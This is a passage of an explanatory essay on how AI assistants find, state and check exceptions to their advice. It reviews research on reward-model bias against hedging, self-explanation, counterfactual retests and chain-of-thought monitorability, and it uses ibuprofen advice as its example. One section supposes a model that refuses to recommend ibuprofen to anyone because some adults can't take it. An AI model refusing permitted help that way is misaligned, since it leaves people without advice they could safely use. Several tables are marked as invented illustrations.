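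Different hedges also had similar meanings, so the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of words. Most models seemed to rank hedges in a consistent order from one set of questions to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges.

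Neither a perfectly consistent hedge nor a calibrated percentage can reflect a fact the user hasn't mentioned. A model that recommends ibuprofen every time someone asks about a sprained ankle gets a confidence of 1.0 on this measure, so the measure would not call for a hedge.

### How training may favour direct answers

Assistants probably hedge too little partly because the reward models used in training prefer direct answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on questions with known answers, comparing direct answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). A good reward model should follow the ranking in OpenAI's 2025 rules, which put a hedged right answer just below a direct right one and a direct wrong answer last.

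Contrary to this order, the reward models generally scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, they ranked it above the wrong ones less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, one of the strongest reward models scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove this bias without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The team averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "hedging direction", *p* (scaled to length 1). They then subtracted the part of each new answer's list that lay along that direction:

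*h*(corrected) = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

The reward model scored the answer from what was left. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, on average, when the right answer contained a hedge:

| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
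| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

A negative figure means that the hedge slightly helped. The correction almost eliminated the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it still tended to score direct answers higher than hedged ones after the correction, as it should.

The link between this bias and missing failure conditions is an inference. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of the bias assistants pick up in training, and the reward models companies use for their products may differ from these five. The study also tested only a general expression of doubt. "Take ibuprofen unless you take a blood thinner" expresses no doubt about the advice for everyone else, so a reward model might not penalise it.

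The same paper found a second bias, against longer answers, which could matter as much because adding conditions makes an answer longer. When the team expanded correct maths solutions from about 170 words to about 480, the four newer reward models scored them above wrong answers less often. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The makers of these models had tried to stop them from favouring long answers and seem to have overcorrected. A single failure condition adds perhaps ten words, so any penalty would presumably be much smaller, but nothing would offset it if the reward model gave no credit for the condition.

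Removing the penalty on hedges would not fix the omission of exceptions, because a corrected reward model could still score an answer no higher for stating one. A developer who wants assistants to state exceptions has to reward that specifically.

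## How a model finds the exceptions to its advice

An assistant can only state an exception it has found, and much everyday advice has no label or guideline that lists its exceptions. The assistant can look for them in at least five ways. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from related tasks, such as people answering quiz questions and models criticising political debates, so it shows only roughly how well they would work for advice.

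### Five ways to produce candidate conditions

The last column of this table gives invented but plausible results for the sprained ankle.

| Method | What the assistant does | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Answers "When would this advice be wrong?" | Stomach ulcers, kidney disease, blood thinners, late pregnancy |
| Critical questions | Works through a standard list, such as Walton's | A clash with another of the user's goals, such as keeping a blood thinner working safely |
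| Imagined failure | Assumes the advice has already gone badly and explains why | The ankle was broken, and the user kept walking on it because the pain had eased |
| Retrieval | Looks up the label or a guideline | The label's warnings, plus asthma and chickenpox from the NHS page |
| Varying the facts | Answers again with one fact changed | The advice changes if the user is 30 weeks pregnant, but not if they are left-handed |

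Asking the model directly for exceptions takes one extra prompt. This should work well for common drugs, but the model may also invent exceptions to advice that has none. Critical questions make the model consider exceptions it might otherwise miss. Imagining that the advice has failed can expose a mistaken premise, such as the assumption that an ankle isn't broken. A drug label doesn't warn about that because it covers the drug and not the diagnosis.

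Retrieval is probably the safest method where a good reference exists, since specialists have already checked the conditions and set any cut-offs. When it fails, the cause can be hard to identify. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal assistant may give a wrong answer because its search missed the exception, or because the model read the exception and then dropped it.

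An assistant can look for exceptions by changing facts about the user, such as making them 80, 15 or pregnant, and noting when its advice changes. It can also find a cut-off by trying several stages of pregnancy. This resembles the threshold analysis of clinical guidelines. Some exceptions arise only when two things are true together, so pairs of changes are worth testing too, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten facts with three alternative values each need 30 runs, and testing every pair of changes needs another 405 (45 pairs of facts × 9 combinations). The method can't show that a fact matters if nobody thought to vary it.

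An assistant could pool the results of several methods and then cut the list down. No published test seems to compare all five methods on the same advice.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

The classic experiments on this idea used people. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they focus on evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. Their volunteers answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. For half the questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. This made their confidence match their accuracy much better, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or higher.

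A second experiment tested which reasons caused the difference. The volunteers chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then gave a probability.

| What they wrote | Volunteers | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 66 | None |
| One reason against it | 66 | Significant improvement |
| One of each | 68 | Slight improvement, not statistically significant |

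People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 volunteers who were asked to give a reason against their answer wrote only or mostly reasons for it. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

The people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often gave a weak objection that only qualified or questioned their supporting reason. If models behave similarly, a request for pros and cons might produce "ibuprofen may not relieve all of the pain" and omit the warning for people with stomach ulcers. A prompt that asks only for reasons against the advice may therefore work better, although a result about students' quiz answers may not carry over to language models.

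The experiments measured confidence but did not check whether the reasons were true. In the first, confidence rose with the strength of people's main reason for their answer (a correlation of 0.66) but had almost no relation to the strength of their reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting evidence to decide which answers to trust most. A general drop in confidence is more like a hedge than a statement of when an answer would fail.

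Later researchers have mostly accepted the technique. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on the causes of overconfidence, describes prompting people to "consider the alternative" as a successful way to reduce it. But when lawyers wrote down reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, their calibration did not improve.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a team assumes before a project starts that it has already failed, and then explains why. The method's reputation rests partly on psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30%. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that this experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it can't show that they were correct.

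Collins also describes a more direct 2010 test, in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. For example, someone who vividly imagines a stomach bleed may give up ibuprofen even though it suits them.

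*Improving Planning*, a thesis that tested premortems with 52 US Army cadets and in the laboratory, says that the method can help people think of more reasons why a plan might fail. Some of the extra reasons may be spurious, however, and Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) noted that researchers had run few controlled, randomized experiments on ways to evaluate plans. Premortems are therefore a reasonable way to generate possible reasons for failure, but there is little evidence yet that those reasons are right.

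### Whether models can write critical questions

*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) tested models more directly on critical questions. It built 129 questions for 51 arguments by filling in Walton's templates, and also had language models write their own. Templates alone gave clumsy questions, and people had to correct about 39% of them. The template questions and the models' questions complemented each other because they tended to challenge different parts of an argument.

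*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents a benchmark for the task with 220 texts, mostly from political debates and online discussions, and nearly 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. In one example, a speaker says that money did not flow into industry because industry wasn't making enough. Asking whether anything else could explain the lack of money is useful, but asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid.

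Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 56.65% of its questions rated useful across three automatic scoring methods, compared with 41.79% for the weakest model. These scores are probably a little low, because a question that matched nothing in the reference set counted as not useful. Some models relied heavily on stock phrasing. Half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as "What evidence does the speaker give for this claim?"

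Thirteen teams then built systems for a competition on the same texts. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning system scored 67.6%, against 52.9% and 44.1% for two simple baselines. Three of the top four teams gave their models descriptions of argumentation schemes, which tended to make the questions more useful but less varied. One of those three did poorly with the schemes for practical reasoning and expert opinion, the two that matter most for advice.

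The winners described their method in Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. One model wrote eight questions, half of them guided by schemes, and another selected the best three. In a test with small models, the way the three questions were chosen mattered a great deal:

| How the system chose three of the eight questions | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.9% |
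| A small language model chose | 59.3% |
| Perfect choice, using the human labels | 93.5% |

The small model had therefore usually written enough good questions, but its partner couldn't tell which they were. Larger models have trouble with this too. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions without reference answers, the models' agreement with people never rose above 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators had reached 0.54 with each other. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask critical questions about research, found that leading commercial models predicted human ratings poorly.

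The benchmark treats a question as invalid if it introduces a concept that is not in the text, which is an awkward rule for advice. "Do you take a blood thinner?" would be an invalid response to "Take ibuprofen for your ankle", even though it may be the most useful question to ask. The scores therefore measure how well models find weaknesses in what a speaker has said, not how well they recall relevant facts that the speaker left out. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

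The rule does have a purpose. In one of the hardest texts, Hillary Clinton says she stopped supporting an agreement once she saw its terms, but doesn't name it. Many of the competing systems made up which agreement she meant.

### Reasoning with rules that have exceptions

A model also has to understand what an exception does to a general rule. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested this with 28 models and 20 reasoning patterns. For example, a model that reads that birds fly, penguins don't fly and Tweety is a penguin should infer that Tweety doesn't fly. On the 15 least controversial patterns, with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right about 96% of the time.

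Asking the models to reason step by step often made them worse. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points. The effect ranged from a loss of 41.5 points for Llama 2 Chat 70B to a gain of 17.4 for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers from three models and found that some treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or applied a standard of strict logical proof where a reasonable presumption was enough. A model that made the same mistake about ibuprofen might refuse to recommend it to anyone because some adults can't take it.

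The models also had trouble distinguishing "usually" from "always". On the simplest pattern, they correctly accepted the everyday inference 80.5% of the time on average. But when asked whether the conclusion followed deductively, which it doesn't, they were right only 25.1% of the time. A model that treats "usually" as "always" is unlikely to look for exceptions.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, found a different kind of instability in seven open models. After a model agreed that birds fly, they told it that penguins don't and asked again. All seven became significantly less likely to accept the general rule, although the exception doesn't make it false. Many also dropped the rule after reading a supporting example ("owls fly") or an irrelevant statement about garden hoes. An assistant with this fault might identify the blood thinner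 exception and then withdraw sound advice altogether.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length, so step-by-step prompting may no longer cause the same harm. Both studies also supplied the exceptions in the question, so they tested whether models could use an exception. A model might pass without being able to find one.

### Missing, inventing and misattaching exceptions

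A model can get an exception wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| Failure | In the ankle example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an exception | Recommends ibuprofen and says nothing about blood thinners | Search more widely, or look up a reference |
| Inventing one | Warns left-handed users not to take it | Check each candidate before stating it |
| Attaching a true one to the wrong claim | Recommends paracetamol "unless you are late in pregnancy" | Tie each exception to the advice it limits |

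The last mistake is easy to miss because the warning is correct for ibuprofen. If a model gives the same warning about paracetamol, it could lead a pregnant woman to avoid the painkiller that is usually best for her.

Chen and colleagues measured something close to all three failures in models reading legal texts. Their benchmark, NormBench, contains 2,290 items from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. For each item, a model had to map which clause overrides which and point to the exact words that support each part of the map. Legally trained annotators had checked and corrected the reference maps.

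Models had the most trouble with advice structured like the NHS guidance on ibuprofen in pregnancy, which is to avoid it unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it, because the "unless" clause is an exception to an exception. A model that drops the clause could tell a pregnant woman to ignore her doctor's recommendation, and one that applies it to the general rule for adults could tell everyone with a sore ankle to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen.

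| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions found, where the text had some | 57% | 64% | 62% |
| Passages cited that the text did not support | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Attachment score with no exceptions | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Attachment score with one layer of exceptions | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Attachment score when exceptions had exceptions | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

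The attachment score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's links that were correct with the share of the correct links that it found. It is low even for rules without exceptions, partly because the scoring is strict. Human annotators agreed exactly on how the exceptions attached in only 65.9% of cases before discussing their differences. The drop from one row to the next is therefore more informative than the scores. Chen and colleagues report that deeper nesting still made the task harder when they compared texts of similar length. Models often identified the correct layers of exceptions but linked them to the wrong words.

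The figures for unsupported passages don't show how often models invented an exception outright, because they cover every part of the map and may include slightly wrong quotations. The models also read 500 Chinese provisions and their official English translations, and they often produced different maps for the two versions of the same provision. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average match of only 0.38 out of 1.

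Chen and colleagues then tested whether a written map of the exceptions would help models answer legal questions. They compared accuracy with and without the map on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks:

| Questions | Model | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law contained an exception | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| The law contained an exception | GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 38.2% |
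| An exception applied to the case | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.7% | 32.0% |
| An exception applied to the case | GPT-4o mini | 42.2% | 38.0% |

The map helped DeepSeek mainly when an exception applied, and it made GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, less accurate in both groups. Writing out every exception before answering is therefore not a safe default for every model. Most everyday advice is simpler than a tax code, and an assistant can often avoid nesting by giving each group of people its own sentence. "If you're pregnant, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor or pharmacist has recommended it" leaves little doubt about which people and which drug the exception covers.

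## Checking that a stated condition is real

A search for exceptions turns up real ones, irrelevant ones and ones the model made up, and they can all sound equally sensible. Researchers need to check both whether a condition changes the model's own advice and whether it changes what the right advice is. They can check the first by running the model again, but the second needs evidence from outside the model.

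The answers can combine in four ways. The model's behaviour in this table is invented.

| Fact about the user | Does the model's advice change? | Does the right advice change? | What to do with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a blood thinner | Yes, it says to ask a pharmacist first | Yes | State it |
| Had chickenpox as a child | Yes, it switches to paracetamol | No, the caution is for people who have chickenpox now | Leave it out and correct the model |
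| Has kidney disease | No, it still recommends ibuprofen | Yes | State it and correct the model |
| Is left-handed | No | No | Leave it out |

In the two middle rows, checking the model's behaviour gives the wrong result. A model can warn people who have had chickenpox against taking ibuprofen and then withhold it from them. Its behaviour matches its warning, so the check would pass a false condition. A model can also correctly list kidney disease as an exception and then wrongly recommend ibuprofen to someone who mentions having it. The check would reject the condition because the advice contradicts it.

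### The counterfactual retest

A *counterfactual retest* asks the model the same question in a fresh session with one fact changed, to see whether its advice changes. For the sprained ankle, a developer could run one like this:

1. Ask what to take for a sprained ankle and record the advice.
2. Write a second version with one added fact, such as "I take warfarin", in words that don't hint that the fact matters.
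3. Put the second version to the model in a new session, where it can't see its first answer or any warning it gave.
4. Repeat both versions, perhaps 20 times each, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
5. Do the same with an irrelevant fact of about the same length, such as "I take the bus". This is a *placebo condition*, and it shows how often the mere mention of something shifts the answer.
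6. Count how many runs of each version recommend ibuprofen without reservation, and compare the real fact with the placebo.

Some invented results show how to read the counts:

| Added sentence | Runs recommending ibuprofen, out of 20 | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | |
| "I take the bus" (placebo) | 18 | |
| "I take warfarin" | 1 | −17 |
| "I'm left-handed" | 17 | −1 |
| "I had chickenpox as a child" | 11 | −7 |

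Warfarin clearly changes the advice, chickenpox probably does, and handedness doesn't. If mentioning chickenpox made no difference, a gap of seven or more would still appear about 3% of the time, so a developer who tested 30 irrelevant facts this way should expect about one false alarm.

The new session in step 3 matters because seeing an earlier answer can change a model's next one. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for treatment. They then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds, for example that one was a veteran, and asked again, either with the model's first answer visible or without it. The average effect of the added sentence differed significantly between the two versions in 16 of 32 comparisons. Seeing the first answer moved the model further towards the second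 patient in 11 of those and had the opposite effect in the other five, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. As a placebo, they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, and the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. They also re-examined an earlier study of triage advice that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a larger effect than rewording produced.

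The placebo is still needed when the question is repeated. In the same triage data, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The placebo should also change about as much text as the real fact does, because heavier rewording changes more answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase altered more of the text. Their method could still detect a real effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of two models changed its answer 87% of the time.

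A placebo can't show whether the model is reacting to a stated fact or to something that fact implies. "I take warfarin," for example, also suggests an older person with a heart problem. Adding a version that mentions an irregular heartbeat but no medicine would help separate the two. But each version requires more runs, and the five in the table already need 100. Retests therefore suit a developer checking common questions in advance, or building a reward for training, better than an assistant in the middle of a conversation.

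### Asking the model where its advice changes

It would be much cheaper to ask the model which facts would change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could tell them, using three simple prediction tasks:

| Prediction | Facts supplied | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age and education | 1,920 |
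| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors | 1,600 |
| Does this person have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol | 1,936 |

Because there were so few facts, the team could test each model on every possible case and map exactly where its prediction switched. They then gave the model a case and its own prediction, and asked it to change the facts so that it would have predicted the opposite.

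A revision is *valid* if the model really does make the opposite prediction when it meets the revised case in a new session. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have worked. The team measured how far a valid revision overshot:

excess distance = distance to the model's revision − distance to the nearest case that switches the prediction

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset.

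The models could manage validity or minimality, but not both:

| What the model had to provide | Average validity on the income data | Exactly the nearest case, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that switches the prediction | 97% | 2.9% |
| The smallest such change | 36% | 14.9% |

When any valid change would do, the models made larger changes than they needed to. The revisions from OpenAI's o3 were always valid but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house the data allowed. When o3 had to find the smallest change, only about 40% of its revisions were valid, though those overshot by no more than 0.02. No model found the exact nearest case more than 32% of the time on any task.

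Mayne and colleagues ruled out several benign explanations for the failures. Twenty wordings of the request gave much the same results. The switching point wasn't shifting with the wording of the prediction task either, since 91.4% of one model's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings. The models that reason at length before answering could compare distances almost perfectly. However, in 30 samples of written reasoning from one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the team found no attempt to predict what the model would say. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised its validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

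These results are a warning about any cut-off that a model states from introspection. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen up to week 19 of pregnancy and advises against it from week 20, which is roughly the limit MedlinePlus gives. A woman who is 10 weeks pregnant asks when the advice would change:

| The model's reply | Valid? | Minimal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At 39 weeks" | Yes | No, it is 19 weeks too late | A woman at 25 weeks thinks ibuprofen is fine for her |
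| "At 12 weeks" | No | Not applicable | Women at 12 to 19 weeks avoid a drug the model would recommend to them |
| "At 20 weeks" | Yes | Yes | The statement matches the model's advice |

In the experiment, models mostly gave the first kind of reply when any change would do, and usually the second kind when they had to find the smallest change. Retests are a better way to find the cut-off. If the advice switches only once, a developer can find the week where it switches in about six tries by halving the range each time, with repeated runs for each try. This would show only where this model's advice changes, not whether 20 weeks is the right limit.

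The datasets were artificial and had at most four facts, while a real user has hundreds. Mayne and colleagues expected models to struggle more with richer cases.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models, many of them newer, a wider range of questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a given edit to a question would change their answer. They compared the replies with what each model did over repeated runs. A model whose answer changes with only 5% of edits can score 95% by always replying "no", so they subtracted the score of the best simple guess. On the resulting scale, where 0 is no better than that guess and 1 is the highest achievable score, the best model averaged 0.147.

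One failure involved a school maths problem to which Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models were shown the original and the edited problem, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same.

Larger models seem more likely to state real conditions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models edit film reviews and short statements so that their own classification would flip. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Prompting the model to identify the key evidence first made its edits look more like human reasoning, but overall they flipped the classification less often. A condition that comes with a persuasive reason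 may therefore be no more likely to pass a retest.

Harry Mayne also led a more encouraging study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Other models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

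gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

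So a model's account of its reasons is informative on average, but an individual statement can still be badly wrong. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because an account could correctly include age as a factor in the prediction but give the wrong age at which the prediction switches.

Even a good explanation won't let an observer reliably predict an erratic model. If a model gives its most common answer in only 60% of runs, an observer who knows that answer will still be wrong 40% of the time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in a small model, Olmo3-7B, that was trained to reason more briefly. Before training, the model's diabetes predictions followed patients' glucose levels almost perfectly, and it cited glucose in its reasoning as the deciding factor. Afterwards it still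 cited glucose, but its predictions followed glucose levels less reliably. The share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain from reading the reasoning fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A developer should therefore check that the original advice is stable before testing any conditions on it.

### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, combine these tests into a *reliance certificate*, a record of how far one recommendation holds up when the question changes. It covers choices between two options and has four tiers:

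| Tier | Test | In the ankle example | Category if the model reverses its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat the question | Is ibuprofen or paracetamol better for an adult with a sprained ankle? | No warrant |
| 1 | Ask the same thing in another form | Swap the two drugs, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| 2 | Narrow the case | An adult who takes a blood thinner | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | Broaden the case, or move to a related one | Anyone with a sprained ankle, or an adult with a fever | Basic warrant |

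The lowest tier in which a recommendation reverses determines its category, and a recommendation that holds in every test gets strong warrant. In the main version, another model wrote eight narrower cases and eight broader or related cases for each question.

*Conditional warrant* means the recommendation holds for the case as stated but fails in some reasonable narrower version of it. The ibuprofen advice is an example. Tier 2 is essentially a batch of counterfactual retests, and each case that reverses the choice is a candidate failure condition. A reversal in tier 3 suggests a scope limit instead. However, tier 2 has no placebo, and the model answers each narrower case only once, so one odd reply can produce a spurious condition.

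Vardi and Sedoc checked the certificate in several ways. Eighteen people compared the original and altered questions, and most agreed with the intended tier for 23 of 24 alterations. On 100 everyday choices, independent people tended to agree on the recommendations with stronger warrant. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of seven models and was not significant for the smallest. The categories also differed from the models' stated confidence. Two models gave 100% confidence in their choice of whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed that choice when asked again.

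The most demanding test used 40 questions that subject experts had written or reviewed, with ten intended for each of four categories. The certificate matched the intended category on 30% of questions for the lowest-scoring model, GPT-4.1 nano, and 60% for the highest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing would match 25%. The ten questions intended as conditional are the most relevant to failure conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average category on these was halfway between conditional and basic, which implies that it rated at least three of the ten too highly. In those cases the experts knew of an exception, but none of the narrower cases reversed the model's choice.

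Such misses can happen because the generated cases didn't include the exception, or because they did and the model gave the wrong advice anyway. Vardi and Sedoc point out that too few test cases can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. They also describe a "stubborn" model, which gets strong warrant for everything because it never changes its answer. A model that recommended ibuprofen to everyone, regardless of kidney function, would get a perfect certificate, because the certificate records the model's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of what is true.

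Agreement between people doesn't prove that a stated condition is real. People split almost evenly when asked whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two Claude models kept the same choice through every test.

### Checking against the outside world

Checking whether a condition changes the right advice requires a source other than the model. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with doctors' judgements, combines this check with a retest of the model. It excludes every case where rewording the patient's story changed the doctors' majority verdict, so a model has no good reason to change its advice in the cases that remain. But when the rewording made patients sound unsure of themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether they needed a medical visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. Without the doctors' verdicts, a retest would have shown that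 the tone affected the model's advice, but not that it shouldn't have.

Four kinds of outside evidence are available for medical advice, each with its own blind spot:

| Source | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guideline | Exceptions that a panel has weighed, often with a cut-off and an action | Most drug interactions |
| Drug database | That two drugs clash, and how serious the harm could be | How likely the harm is for this person |
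| Expert review | Conditions that no reference lists | Exceptions that nobody put to the reviewers |
| Recorded outcomes | That people with the condition did worse after following the advice | Rare harms, and other reasons why those people did worse |

Dumbreck and colleagues found that the NICE guidelines mention few drug interactions, so a condition missing from a guideline may still be true. A drug database is a better place to check whether two medicines interact. Expert review is slower but can take individual circumstances into account, as it did when experts reviewed the exceptions that American doctors recorded.

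Recorded outcomes are the most accurate check, but they require data on many people. Suppose ibuprofen causes a stomach bleed in 1 in 1,000 ordinary users and in 3 in 1,000 of those with some condition. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 8,000 people in each group. The groups must also be alike in other respects, because otherwise the difference may arise only because one group was sicker to begin with. This may have happened with the British patients whom doctors excluded from quality targets.

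Some other kinds of advice are easier to check. If an assistant says that its code for finding the smallest number in a list fails when every number is positive, anyone can test this by running the code on 3, 5 and 8. A calculation can confirm how many trips make a travel pass worthwhile. But for advice about a career change, there may be no reference, no agreed experts and no outcome for years, so a retest may be the only practical check.

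### Exceptions that are too broad

A condition can be real and still cover the wrong people. *DeFAb*, a dataset by Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), deals with this problem. In its introductory example, a small theory predicts that birds fly, and then someone observes a penguin that doesn't. The right exception covers all penguins, because an exception for that one penguin would leave the same mistake in place for the next, and an exception for all birds would discard correct predictions about sparrows.

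The dataset's real tasks use facts from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. After a model proposes an exception, a conventional program works out all of the theory's predictions before and after the change. The program accepts the exception only if the mistaken prediction has gone and all the others remain. To test this checker, Cooper and colleagues wrote deliberately over-broad exceptions for 36 tasks. All of them removed the mistaken prediction, but the checker rejected 34 because they also removed predictions that should have stayed.

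The checker accepts exceptions that are too narrow, even those that name only the one observed case. Simple automatic repairs of this kind solved every task in the test set. Cooper and colleagues are therefore developing a stricter version, which adds cases that the exception should also cover. An answer will pass only if it removes all the predictions it should and no others.

The stricter rule carries over easily to advice. Suppose the assistant has learned that ibuprofen is wrong for a user who takes warfarin, and has to word the exception:

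| Exception | User on warfarin | User on apixaban, another blood thinner | User on a hay fever tablet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unless you take warfarin" | Warned | Not warned | Not warned | Too narrow |
| "Unless you take a blood thinner" | Warned | Warned | Not warned | Right |
| "Unless you take any other medicine" | Warned | Warned | Warned | Too broad |

All three wordings would pass a single retest with warfarin, because the advice changes for that user in each case. The developer also has to test people just inside and just outside the group the wording describes. Somebody must first decide which of these people the exception should cover, and the program can't make that decision. Cooper and colleagues stress that an accepted answer is correct only relative to the theory supplied. If that theory wrongly included a clash between hay fever tablets and ibuprofen, the checker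 would select the third wording.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures show how good a whole list of stated conditions is, which checking the conditions one at a time does not. Both require a reference list of real conditions. *Precision* is the share of stated conditions that are real, and *recall* is the share of real conditions that are stated.

Suppose the reference list for ibuprofen has eight conditions. An assistant states six, of which four are on the reference list and two (being left-handed and having had chickenpox as a child) are false:

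precision = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

recall = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. An assistant that mentions only blood thinners has 100% precision but 12.5% recall, while one that warns about as many facts as possible may reach 100% recall with hardly any precision. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only precision when they checked whether models had edited the words that people considered important, because they wanted small edits and rewarding recall would have encouraged bigger ones. Ignoring recall would be dangerous for warnings, because an omitted condition may be the one that harms someone.

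Plain recall also treats a stomach ulcer and chickenpox as equally important. Weighting each condition by the harm that a warning could prevent corrects this. With invented weights that add up to 100, the comparison looks like this:

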